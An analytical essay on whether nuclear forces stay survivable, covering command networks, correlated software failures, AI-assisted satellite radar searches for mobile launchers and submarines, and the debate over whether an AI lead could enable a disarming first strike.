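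More is public about the prime minister's letters to submarine captains than about most such arrangements. *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (tompashby, 2026) reports a Ministry of Defence reply from July 2026, when Andy Burnham was succeeding Keir Starmer. The ministry referred to letters then aboard the submarines and said that nobody keeps them once they are replaced. The Cabinet Office administers the letters, and the ministry held no record of the command options. Gower adds that in a crisis the prime minister may name deputies who can order a launch if the prime minister dies.

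The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. In the early 1980s its leaders feared that American missiles in Europe, eight minutes' flight from Moscow, could kill them before they responded. According to Edelman, the original plan was fully automatic. Once activated, the system would wait a set time for an order to stop, and if none came it would launch rockets that transmitted the order to retaliate. The Soviets rejected that version, and the one they deployed appears to have left the decision to an officer in a hardened command centre.

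In principle, Perimeter could enable any leg to launch if its crews can receive the rockets' signal. The system's present state is much less clear, and the newest source Edelman cites on it is an American intelligence report from 2017. The original design required someone to activate the system in advance. If that is still true, Perimeter would protect Russia less well against a surprise attack, when its submarines and launchers are also most exposed, than in a crisis. Cortino and Murphy describe an American counterpart, developed in 1961, that would have ridden on a long-range missile and broadcast launch codes to the forces below.

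A government can also delegate the authority to launch. By the end of 1956 President Eisenhower had allowed five senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in air defence without further approval. A second order let commanders retaliate if a Soviet attack kept them from reaching the president. President Johnson reaffirmed these orders in 1964, although Kennedy had denied delegating any such power. The orders covered the forces under those commanders, whichever leg they belonged to.

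No comparable American order is publicly known to be in force. Cortino and Murphy describe a rule that the network must always carry out a president's launch order and must never allow a launch without presidential authority. That rule doesn't strictly exclude authority granted in advance, as Eisenhower granted it. But each additional person who can launch makes an unauthorised launch more likely, as well as making retaliation more certain.

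China seems to be moving the other way. Edelman describes nuclear decisions as extraordinarily concentrated in Xi Jinping personally. Chinese leaders have also been reluctant to give the armed services custody of warheads in peacetime, and a survivable submarine patrol would require better communications than China has had. Xi could decide quickly if warned of an attack, but an attacker who isolated him might delay every leg of China's force at once.

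The larger powers also protect the centre itself by putting command posts in aircraft or deep underground. The United States has four E-4B aircraft, converted Boeing 747s from which a president could direct a war. Cortino and Murphy write that one is always in the air, but Edelman quotes a Pentagon handbook that says only that one is always ready to take off within minutes. The difference matters because an aircraft on the ground survives a surprise attack only if its crew is warned in time.

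The Navy's E-6B aircraft can relay orders to all three American legs. The aircraft can also launch the silo missiles directly if the control centres on the ground are lost, though they still need the president's order. The Navy plans to keep the E-6B until 2038. The E-4Bs are nearing the end of their service life, and Edelman found no date for their successor to enter service. The fleets are small enough for chance accidents to matter. In 2019, serious accidents damaged two E-6Bs, one of which hit a bird.

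Russia and China have invested more in deep bunkers. Russia is thought to have deep command posts under two mountains in the Urals, Kosvinsky and Yamantau, and President Putin said in 2020 that a very secure new facility, possibly an extension of an old one, was nearly complete. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building an underground command complex on a site of about 1,500 acres south-west of Beijing. A bunker can keep leaders alive, but every leg still depends on their orders, which have to get out. Its protection also depends on hardening, which Press thinks accurate weapons have largely defeated.

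### Whether redundant systems fail separately

Defenders of the large networks reply that an attacker would have to defeat many different systems at once. Gower says the British network has no single point of failure and sends each order by several routes, at least one of which could survive a devastating attack. If four routes each have a 0.1 chance of failing, all four fail one time in 10,000 when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when a single flaw underlies every failure. The routes' faults may not be independent even if they use different radios and software.

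Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this assumption for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to write the same simulated missile-defence program without discussing it. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by running several versions of a program side by side and taking the majority answer, which works well if the versions fail independently.

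Each program first had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases. Six never failed, and the worst gave the right answer more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that there would have been about 127 joint failures if the programs had failed independently.

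Among individual pairs, one Virginia program failed 323 times, and a particular California program failed on every one of those occasions. If the two had failed independently, their separate failure rates would imply less than one joint failure. Another pair failed together 15 times, close to the 11 expected under independence. Some pairs therefore shared a serious weakness while others had almost nothing in common, and nobody could have identified which pairs did from the programs' separate failure rates.

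About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. More than one forgot that three points on a straight line can lie in two different orders as seen from one of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They did not blame the instructions, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

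Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result concerned one small program and that they did not know whether it would extend to others. It showed only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory promises, not that they are useless. Advocates of the method attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some of them of misdescribing it.

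Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and found the same pattern. They gave the original instructions to 69 combinations of AI model, coding tool and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first tests. On a million cases, these programs produced 429 joint failures, against 115 expected if they had failed independently. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but with independent failures the average would have fallen below one. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and colleagues traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous instructions, which every team building from the same document would share.

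These experiments are evidence against multiplying the failure rates of separately written systems to estimate the chance that they all fail together. They do not show that every route in a national command network would fail at once. A network needs only one working route to deliver the order, and on each test case in the 1986 experiment, at least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer. The routes also differ physically, and a fault in a satellite receiver has no obvious counterpart in a buried cable. The danger is greatest where the routes share something, such as a component or the rules for recognising a genuine order.

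The test cases were random, so even the shared weaknesses appeared in only about one case in 800, but an enemy who knew of such a weakness could choose the case that triggers it. A long record of successful tests is therefore weak evidence about an attack. Gower reports that the British network has delivered every test firing message in more than 50 years of patrols, but all of them were in peacetime. Hayes's criticism of American reliability estimates extends to command procedures, since commanders may wrongly expect to keep control of their forces under nuclear attack.

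More testing cannot settle the matter. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independent failure when the required reliability is extremely high, and that the other arguments for the assumption are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

### AI that finds flaws and AI that repairs them

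If AI makes it much easier to find flaws in software, a state with better AI might find one that several parts of a rival's network share. But AI can also help the rival find and remove that flaw. It could also help with formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program has a particular property. Such proofs have traditionally taken experts years to write. Those for seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 20 person-years. AI that writes these proofs could make formal verification practical for much more software.

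Unlike even a million tests, a proof covers every case within its stated limits, including the rare ones an attacker would look for. But it covers only the property that someone chose to prove. A proof might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A program from the 1986 experiment could have passed such a check and still misjudged three points on a line. Catching that mistake would require a correct statement of what the designers intended and a proof that the program does it.

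The attacker needs only one flaw that matters, and can keep it secret. The owner of the network has to find and repair every such flaw, then install the repairs without disrupting a system that must always work. However, the owner can test repairs on the network's own code and equipment. The attacker cannot rehearse on the real network, and may not learn that a repair has removed the flaw.

The speed of repair therefore matters a great deal. Suppose the owner has a 0.1 chance each month of finding and removing a flaw. The chance that the flaw is still there after a year is 0.9 to the twelfth power, or 0.28. If AI raises the monthly chance to 0.3, the chance that the flaw remains falls to about 0.01. If the owner cannot update the system for years, the flaw stays during that time, no matter how good the AI is at repairing flaws.

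Nuclear command networks contain many systems of that last kind. Edelman describes American equipment that is past its planned life and for which parts are no longer available. Such old systems can be less exposed to attack through computer networks. Cortino and Murphy note that the replacements rely more on internet-like networks, which may not have been proven under attack. The changeover may be the riskiest period, when new software is in service before anyone has verified it.

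AI will probably help attackers find flaws more than it helps owners fix them at first, because an attacker can use a discovery at once, while a repair has to be tested and installed. Later the advantage should shift to the owner, if it verifies its own systems. A state that is behind in AI can still use improved open-source libraries, but it would have to check its secret military software with the tools it has, so a rival's large and lasting lead could keep its network vulnerable for longer.

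A warhead could destroy a command post even if its software were flawless. A successful cyberattack would not necessarily prevent retaliation. Causing a short delay might give the attacker more time to strike the silos and bombers, but cutting off all communication from London would give a British submarine captain reason to begin the process that ends with opening the prime minister's letter of last resort.

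## One radar constellation searching for launchers and submarines

Pimpale proposes a constellation of radar satellites, with AI reading the images, to detect submarines, and adds that the "exact same" constellation could locate truck-mounted missile launchers. This would link the legs on the attacker's side, whereas a flaw in the command network would link them on the defender's side. The United States is already planning a constellation of this kind and expects to launch the first satellite in 2028. During the Cold War and in Iraq, the hunters needed different equipment to find submarines and launchers that had left their bases. A single sensor that could find both would remove much of that difference.

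### From echoes to a track

Satellite cameras need daylight and a clear sky. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that a camera in orbit can see the ground only about 30 percent of the time on average. In a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, they found that all four were visible at once for 64 hours, or 0.7 percent of the year. That is close to the 0.8 percent (0.3 to the fourth power) expected if the weather at each base were independent. Radar avoids the problem because microwaves pass through cloud and the satellite supplies its own illumination.

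The sharpness of an ordinary radar depends on the size of its antenna. From 600 kilometres away, a three-metre antenna using three-centimetre waves illuminates a patch about six kilometres wide. To distinguish objects one metre apart, the antenna would have to be about 18 kilometres long. Synthetic-aperture radar uses the satellite's motion instead. The satellite sends pulses to one side as it flies and records every echo, and a computer combines them as if one enormous antenna had received them all. The best commercial satellites can show details of about 25 centimetres this way, but the operator has to choose between scanning a wide area coarsely and holding the beam on one spot for a sharp image.

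The computer builds the image as if nothing on the ground were moving, so a moving truck may appear smeared or in the wrong place. Moving-target radar detects the truck by the slight shift in the frequency of its echo compared with the echo from the ground. The shift is hard to measure from a satellite travelling at seven kilometres a second, roughly 800 times faster than a truck at 30 kilometres an hour, but the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 has detected cars moving as slowly as eight kilometres an hour. When a launcher parks, its echo no longer has this shift, and the searcher has to return to still images.

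Revisit time is the gap between one look at a place and the next. Pimpale puts the present gap for radar satellites at about 30 minutes. In that time, a launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could go anywhere within 15 miles, an area of about 700 square miles. Cutting the gap to one minute would shrink the area by a factor of 900, to 0.8 square miles. Half an hour is therefore a long time in a search for trucks, although The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* claims that radar and cameras together can already provide almost real-time surveillance of the whole world.

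The flight time of the attacker's missile matters too. Even if the satellites never lose sight of a launcher, a warhead that takes ten minutes to arrive is aimed at where the launcher was ten minutes earlier. Unless the warhead can receive new coordinates in flight, the launcher may be miles away by then, as a Scud launcher could have been in 1991.

The last step, data fusion, combines separate observations into a track. Software aligns reports from different satellites, identifies which ones belong to the same object, estimates its speed and heading, and predicts where it should appear next. It can also use photographs and intercepted radio signals. If it combines the wrong reports, it may track an ordinary lorry or a submarine that does not exist.

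### Trucks that reflect radar

A missile launcher is a large metal vehicle on a road that reflects radar directly. Pimpale considers finding one a fundamentally easier technical problem than finding a submarine, and notes that the American E-8 JSTARS radar aircraft could already tell tanks from trucks. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reported that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on searching for mobile launchers.

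For years the main obstacle was cost. Fetter and Sankaran describe a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study of a constellation of 21 large satellites, which would have cost $33–46 billion to design and build and about as much again to operate for 20 years. The constellation could have imaged a given area at one-metre resolution only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have required 88 satellites, with each additional one costing roughly $1 billion.

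Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, later modelled the whole task in *Hide and Seek*, his 2021 MIT thesis. He simulated the use of satellite constellations to track launchers, estimated how uncertain the attacker would be about each launcher's position, and calculated how to cover the uncertain areas with warheads. Tracking required 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and would cost a few hundred billion dollars in total.

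Small satellites have weakened the argument that such a constellation would cost too much. The Finnish company ICEYE builds radar satellites that weigh 85 kilograms and cost $5–10 million each. By Fetter and Sankaran's figures, each can search ground at about a hundredth the rate of one of the large satellites in the 2007 study. About 2,100 of them would therefore match the search rate of the original 21, for $10–21 billion before launch costs. They would be worse at detecting slow vehicles because their antennas are smaller. But the price has already fallen a long way without AI-assisted engineering, which Pimpale expects to reduce it further.

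MacDonald's other objection, that cheap countermeasures defeat the tracking, has held up better. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argues that other scholars have underestimated launchers by assuming that their crews would operate them badly, and that simple changes in how the crews operate would protect them at present. In an earlier study of Chinese DF-31 launchers, *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) also doubted that American radar satellites could follow the launchers continuously if China took fairly simple precautions, but concluded that the launchers might not survive anyway because the United States had so many warheads.

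The simplest precaution is to drive only when no satellite is overhead and to stay under cover the rest of the time. This works with a gap of 30 minutes but fails as the gap approaches zero. Other methods do not depend on gaps:

- Crews can drive through mountains, which cast radar shadows because the satellites look sideways.
- Engineers can cover roads with metal mesh fine enough to block the radar, as the mesh in a microwave oven's door does.
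- Decoy launchers can make the attacker waste warheads.
- A launcher can look like an ordinary lorry. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile in a vehicle that looked, from the outside, identical to a common semi-trailer truck.

Pimpale accepts that the defender could put most such measures in place within months, but expects the attacker to respond. Cameras looking straight down can see into valleys and through mesh, so the defender would have to add opaque fabric. A satellite laser might then detect exhaust gases leaking from the tunnel, so the defender would have to seal and ventilate it. The launchers might end up confined to a few hundred miles of covered road. Pimpale compares this to the expensive shelters the United States considered for the MX missile, and thinks the launchers would lose much of the advantage of being mobile.

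This is a good argument about cost, but it doesn't show that the attacker would know each launcher's position. Pimpale's scheme works best if the attacker finishes the constellation before the defender finishes the tunnels. Because the United States has announced its plans, Russia and China have had years to prepare. Pimpale suggests that a state could secretly adapt communications satellites such as Starlink, but doubts that it could keep the secret for long.

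### Submarines that do not

Radar cannot image a submerged submarine. Stapleton's *Maritime Applications of Synthetic Aperture Radar* describes images from the American satellite Seasat, whose radar penetrated only about 1.5 centimetres of seawater. The images seemed to show the seabed 25 metres down because tides changed speed as they flowed over the uneven bottom, which altered the roughness of the waves that the radar recorded.

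Radar might detect a submarine in the same indirect way. A moving submarine pushes water aside, leaves turbulence behind it and mixes layers of different temperature. Some of these disturbances can reach the surface, usually some distance behind the hull. George (2014) simulated radar images of the turbulent wake from a towed sphere and concluded that radar could potentially observe such wakes.

Detecting a wake in favourable conditions is much easier than finding a missile submarine on patrol. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast-moving submarine raises waves of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A satellite might detect them by holding its beam on the right spot, but its operators would have to know where to point it. Its resolution is about ten times worse when it scans a large area. A submarine moving at five knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves, and missile submarines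 on patrol can usually travel slowly at depth.

*Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reviews half a century of American, Soviet and Chinese interest in detecting submarine wakes by radar. It quotes a 2017 Chinese simulation, which found that radar could identify a wake in suitable circumstances, but that the chance fell sharply if the submarine was slow or deep or if the wind was strong. Stefanick finds no evidence that a satellite radar could reliably detect slow, deep submarines while keeping false alarms low. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) also examined sensors in space and did not find that they improved detection.

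Pimpale expects wakes to be more visible in the shallow seas where Russia and China keep many of their submarines, and therefore thinks the radar threatens them more than it threatens the United States. The Yellow Sea is nowhere deeper than 140 metres. But a submarine could still travel there at a depth of 100 metres and a speed of five knots, and busy shipping covers the surface with other wakes. Stefanick adds that radar could help the defender in these waters, because American attack submarines hunting there would have to stay fairly shallow and sometimes move fast, which makes a wake easiest to detect.

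Pimpale also relies on a second constellation, which would carry lidar. Lidar fires laser pulses into the sea and measures the returning light. It could detect even a stationary submarine, down to a depth that Pimpale puts at about 200 metres. CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* traces that figure to a US Navy programme for finding mines, but the programme's laser flies on a helicopter, far closer to the water than a satellite would be.

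Stefanick's figures show how demanding lidar would be from orbit. To put three pulses on a submarine ten metres across, a satellite would have to fire about 2,000 times a second, which at one joule per pulse would require a two-kilowatt laser. Each beam would sample only a thin line of ocean beneath the satellite. With lines 100 metres apart, close enough to cross most submarines somewhere along their length, one beam would cover about 60,000 square kilometres a day. American submarines can patrol almost 300 million square kilometres and still reach targets in Russia. Covering that area once a day would take about 5,000 single-beam satellites.

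Cloud would block many of the laser pulses. It covers between 50 and nearly 80 percent of the sky over the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. Pimpale replies that an attacker can wait for good weather. But if each of five submarines independently had a 0.4 chance of being under clear sky, all five would be under clear sky only about 1 percent of the time. Neither lidar nor radar can see under sea ice, where Russian submarines often operate.

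### What AI can recover

AI can help most with the backlog of images that analysts have had no time to study. *AI and ISR*, a forum essay on AI and military surveillance, considers this backlog one reason launchers have been safe. Software could check every road in every new image, record which vehicles had left a missile garrison, and direct the next satellite to any vehicle it was about to lose track of. If it followed a launcher continuously from the garrison gate, it would not have to recognise it later among a million other trucks.

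A launcher is much harder to identify once its track has broken. Fetter and Sankaran cite a calculation that software mistaking only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, or nearly 20,000 for Russia's 198 mobile launchers. A second look would solve the problem if its mistakes were independent of those in the first, since only one in 10,000 false targets, or about two in total, would be mistaken for launchers again. But a lorry that looks like a launcher in one image will probably look like one in the next, so the attacker would need a different angle or a different kind of sensor.

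AI can also combine weak evidence from many images. If a wake brightens the same patch of sea very slightly in each of 100 images, averaging them reduces random noise tenfold and may reveal the wake. But a submarine moves between images, so the software has to try many possible paths, and each additional path raises the odds of mistaking random noise for a submarine. If the boat is so slow and deep that the surface does not change, the images contain no signal for even a better model to recover.

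Making the software more sensitive to faint wakes also produces more false alarms. Suppose it divides those 300 million square kilometres of ocean into one-kilometre squares and wrongly reports a submarine in one square per million. Each sweep then yields about 300 false contacts, compared with the eight or nine American boats normally at sea. Checking every contact with a drone or aircraft would take far longer than an attacker has.

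The software may also be wrong about how reliable it is. An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles performed well until its testers changed the viewing angle. It was then correct about 25 percent of the time but estimated its success rate at 90 percent. AI has improved enormously since that test was reported in 2021, but a defender may keep its best disguises for wartime, so an attacker cannot test even an excellent model against them. Fetter and Sankaran add that images altered to fool one neural network often fool others developed separately. A second program might therefore repeat the first one's mistake, as the students' programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

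### What the two searches share

The two searches could use the same satellites, radio links to the ground, computers and much of the same software. A model trained on a broad range of radar images could be a starting point for both. It would still have to learn each target from examples, which are easier to collect for launchers. An attacker can photograph a rival's launchers at their garrisons, but it would have to learn about the wakes of deep submarines mostly from its own boats.

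| | Mobile launchers | Submarines |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Echo from the vehicle | Altered waves behind the boat |
| Background | Other vehicles, buildings, hills | Wind, currents, the wakes of ships |
| Hiding places | Tunnels, netting, valleys | Depth, low speed, sea ice |
| Decoys | Dummy launchers, lookalike lorries | Underwater drones that imitate submarines |
| Keeping track | More frequent satellite passes | Drones following under water |
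| Weapon | Nuclear warhead over the road | Nuclear depth charge or torpedo |

Pimpale says that only underwater drones could consistently track a submarine after the satellites had found it. The submarine search would therefore also depend on a fleet of drones, which would not help find launchers.

The weapons also differ. By Pimpale's figures, a one-megaton depth charge can destroy a submarine up to 2.25 miles away. At five knots, a submarine travels about one mile in ten minutes, so one weapon would be enough if the attacker knew its position at launch. At 20 knots, its wake would be easier for the radar to detect, but it could travel nearly four miles in that time and escape a single weapon.

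Suppose that the constellation, including its downlinks and software, has a 0.8 chance of working on the day of the attack. If it works, it has a 0.9 chance of finding every launcher and a 0.2 chance of finding every submarine, which is generous given the evidence on wakes. If it fails, it finds neither force. The chance of finding both is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.144

The chance of finding every launcher is 0.72 and the chance of finding every submarine is 0.16. If the two searches were independent, the chance of both succeeding would be 0.115. It is 0.144, a quarter higher, because both searches depend on the same satellites. Even perfect detection of launchers would raise this joint chance only to 0.16, the chance of finding every submarine, while doubling the chance of detecting the submarines would double it to 0.288.

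The link between the searches also weakens as the constellation becomes more reliable. If it were certain to work, the chance of both searches succeeding would be 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and the two results would be independent. For the same reason, success against launchers is weak evidence of success against submarines. If the attacker learned that the constellation could find every launcher, it would know that the satellites and software worked. It could then raise its estimate for the submarines, but only from 0.16 to 0.2, because finding launchers would not show whether a slow submarine leaves a visible wake.

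### Blinding a shared sensor

If a shared constellation fails, the attacker loses the search for both launchers and submarines. Suppose the attacker instead had one constellation for launchers and another for submarines, each with an independent 0.8 chance of working. The chance that both would fail is 0.04, compared with 0.2 for a single shared constellation. As with using one type of weapon against every leg, the shared system gives the attacker a better chance of finding both forces but also a greater risk of finding neither.

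The defender also has a single system to study and attack. ASPI's *Another lesson from Ukraine for Taiwan’s friends* mentions Chinese experiments with satellites that can approach other countries' satellites and tamper with them. Destroying enough radar satellites would protect both launchers and submarines, but the defender would have to do it before the attacker used the satellites' information. Destroying them in peacetime would risk starting the war the defender feared, and waiting until a surprise attack had begun might be too late.

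Jamming is less drastic and protects a smaller area. A ground transmitter can drown the radar's echoes in noise, although it then reveals its own position. A subtler jammer inserts false objects into the image, which Stefanick says requires very accurate knowledge of the radar satellite's position. Engineers who understood the radar well enough to deceive it could use that knowledge on land and at sea, but they would need some transmitters near the launchers and others near the submarines. Jamming the downlinks would affect both searches at once, whereas netting over a road protects only launchers.

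The main reply is that losing any one satellite would matter little to a large constellation. Fetter and Sankaran make this argument about communications satellites. With 30,000 Starlink satellites in orbit, about two dozen would be high above the horizon at any point on Earth, and one rocket can already carry 60 replacements. A constellation of several hundred radar satellites would be less dense, but it too would lose coverage gradually as the defender destroyed satellites.

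Suppose 300 satellites provide one look a minute at an area where launchers are hiding. If the defender destroys 30, the average gap between looks rises to only about 67 seconds. If it destroys half, the gap is two minutes, and a launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could be anywhere in an area of about three square miles instead of 0.8. An attacker with enough warheads might tolerate that. But if the launcher can reach a tunnel within those two minutes, the attacker may lose track of it, so tracking can fail abruptly even when images are lost gradually.

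Losing satellites would probably hurt the submarine search before the launcher search. One good image can show a launcher clearly, but a submarine's faint wake might appear only after the software had combined many images. By destroying half the satellites, the defender could therefore leave the attacker able to find most launchers but no submarines.

An attack on the ground stations or software of a radar constellation could cut off the images from every satellite at once. In a similar attack at the start of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers disabled large numbers of modems that customers used to connect to a Viasat communications satellite, without touching the satellite itself.

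## One AI lead behind every requirement

A radar constellation links the hunts for launchers and submarines only as far as both can use its images. AI might link them earlier, at the design stage. The same AI could help design radar satellites, underwater drones, warheads and interceptors, so a state with much better AI than its rival might get all of them more cheaply, even though they share few parts. This is the main argument of Pimpale's June 2026 article.

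### Six requirements and their cost

Pimpale lists six things that an attacker must achieve simultaneously.

| Requirement | What cheaper engineering would supply, according to Pimpale | When an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent launch on warning | Fast missiles fired from nearby submarines, and cyberattacks that delay or confuse | If the victim would wait for an explosion anyway |
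| Find and destroy submarines | Radar and lidar satellites, underwater drones | If every boat is in port |
| Find and destroy mobile launchers | The same radar satellites | If all are in garrison, or the victim has none |
| Destroy all silos | More accurate missiles | If the victim has none |
| Stop surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit | If nothing survives |
| Overcome the nuclear taboo | Accurate, low-yield warheads that cause little fallout | If the leaders do not share the taboo |

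The list omits bombers, which Pimpale elsewhere treats as parked targets in peacetime, and covers only an attack on one country. In the longer version of the argument, Pimpale says an attacker may have to disarm the victim's allies too. A Chinese strike on the United States would leave British and French submarines at sea, and those governments might honour their NATO commitments.

Pimpale's central claim is that cost, not physics, has kept all six requirements out of reach. Pimpale measures this with the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The side buying interceptors will run out of money first. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the advantage would reverse.

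That example involves a hundredfold cut in cost. Pimpale forecasts that in the mid-2030s, AI-assisted research could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold. The interceptor would then still cost $1 million, as much as the missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the side firing missiles.

Pimpale examined the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that large savings are plausible. Research and development took 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration, legal work and sales took another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this is office work that AI might do. Building and launching what they sold took the remaining 31 to 51 percent. If AI made the office work free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the cost of building and launching would also have to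 fall by two-thirds to four-fifths.

Pimpale thinks AI could make components much cheaper, because their price includes a lot of office work. A star tracker, the camera that tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The price is high partly because manufacturers sell so few that each one has to cover a large share of the research and testing. An attacker who ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many units even without AI. Cheap intellectual labour should therefore save more per unit on equipment built in small numbers than on weapons built in bulk.

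Missile defence needs a large number of interceptors. By Pimpale's figures, the United States has 44, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. Firing four at each missile would give a 96 percent chance of stopping it, if the shots were independent, but would use up all 44 on 11 missiles. Pimpale suggests putting about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that reliably stopping one North Korean Hwasong-18 missile would take more than 1,600 orbiting interceptors, because they have to be spread around the planet. At that rate, 100,000 could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles finished burning sooner.

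Pimpale connects the nuclear taboo, which isn't itself an engineering problem, to missile accuracy. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands. Better guidance would then help the attacker both destroy silos and weaken the taboo, though it might not overcome the taboo. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union when they alone had nuclear weapons, partly because they did not think the public would tolerate it.

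### Superintelligence and the premises

Pimpale assumes AI that can do most programming and routine office work, and says it need not be superintelligent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed much more in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects billions of automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage nuclear forces on the ground, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a few months might be enough if progress were very fast.

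Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000. But the coalition also spent six weeks hunting Iraq's mobile Scud launchers, and nobody has confirmed that it destroyed one. The same lead that was overwhelming in a tank battle achieved very little against hidden launchers. Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would bring a far larger lead, though he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

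In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang are more cautious about the result but describe the common cause more clearly. They distinguish two kinds of advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower its rivals in other ways while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance as well. They suggest that such a monopoly might come from, for example, a "transparent ocean", AI that locates mobile launchers, or a missile shield. They call superintelligence "a way to fast-track all future military innovation", which would make it a cause of all these breakthroughs.

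The argument that these authors share has five premises:

1. One state gains a large lead in AI and keeps it for years.
2. The lead extends to every kind of intellectual work that the sensors and weapons need.
3. For every requirement, the cost of that work is the main obstacle.
4. The attacker can test, build and deploy the results before its rival reacts.
5. The rival cannot protect even one leg, whether with its own AI or with cheaper measures.

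If all the claims hold, the chance of meeting every requirement is close to the chance of gaining the lead. A large, general lead would be enough to create a common cause. Whether it could disarm a rival depends mostly on the claims that cost is the main obstacle everywhere and that the rival can't save even one leg, because a single exception would make either claim false.

Pimpale says that cost explains all six requirements but argues the point at length for only three: submarines, missile defence and the taboo. The claim is doubtful for submarines. Even a cheaper satellite radar could not find a slow, deep boat that leaves the surface undisturbed. AI might discover some other way of finding the boat, but nobody can estimate the cost of a scientific discovery in advance.

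### The multiple-stage dispute

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains that Silver divided the race into six stages, from an early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance of passing each one. Six 50 percent chances multiply to 1.6 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets put it at about 75 percent.

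Giving each of Pimpale's six requirements an even chance also produces 1.6 percent. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky blames three habits for low estimates like this. People multiply chances without imagining a world in which the earlier stages have already gone well. They overlook other possible routes to the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely.

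All three habits could distort an estimate for a disarming strike. A state that had already learned to follow every mobile launcher and shoot down most missiles would presumably have extraordinary AI, so its chance of finding submarines would be higher than today's figure. Stopping surviving weapons partly substitutes for destroying every weapon in the strike, so the attacker doesn't need to do both perfectly. An analyst who knows little about a requirement may write down 0.5.

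But preferring middling probabilities can also make a strike look too likely. If the true chance of finding every submarine is 0.01 and a cautious analyst writes 0.2, the estimate for the whole strike is 20 times too high. Yudkowsky's complaint applies when the true chance at each stage is high.

*Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a dialogue published on LessWrong, draws an analogy with image generators, which learned to produce hands, birds, pleasing colours and the rest together through one general method. A sceptic could once have listed these as separate requirements and multiplied their chances to argue that no program would meet them all. The dialogue also shows that twenty-four stages at 0.95 each have a combined probability of only 0.29, and that each stage would need a probability of 0.996 for the combined figure to reach 0.9.

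The image-generator analogy supports the idea that one capability can solve many apparently separate problems. It fits a disarming strike less well because no adversary was trying to make hands harder to draw, whereas navies redesign submarines to defeat new sensors.

Other writers, including Jeff Kaufman, defend the method of multiplying stages. Kaufman had used it to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death to revive them later) would work, and Yudkowsky considered his estimate an especially bad example. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replied that every figure in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. He accepts that it is hard to imagine properly what one would believe after several surprises. But businesses use the same method to estimate how many visitors will become customers, and he thinks it works much better for them than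 guessing the final number.

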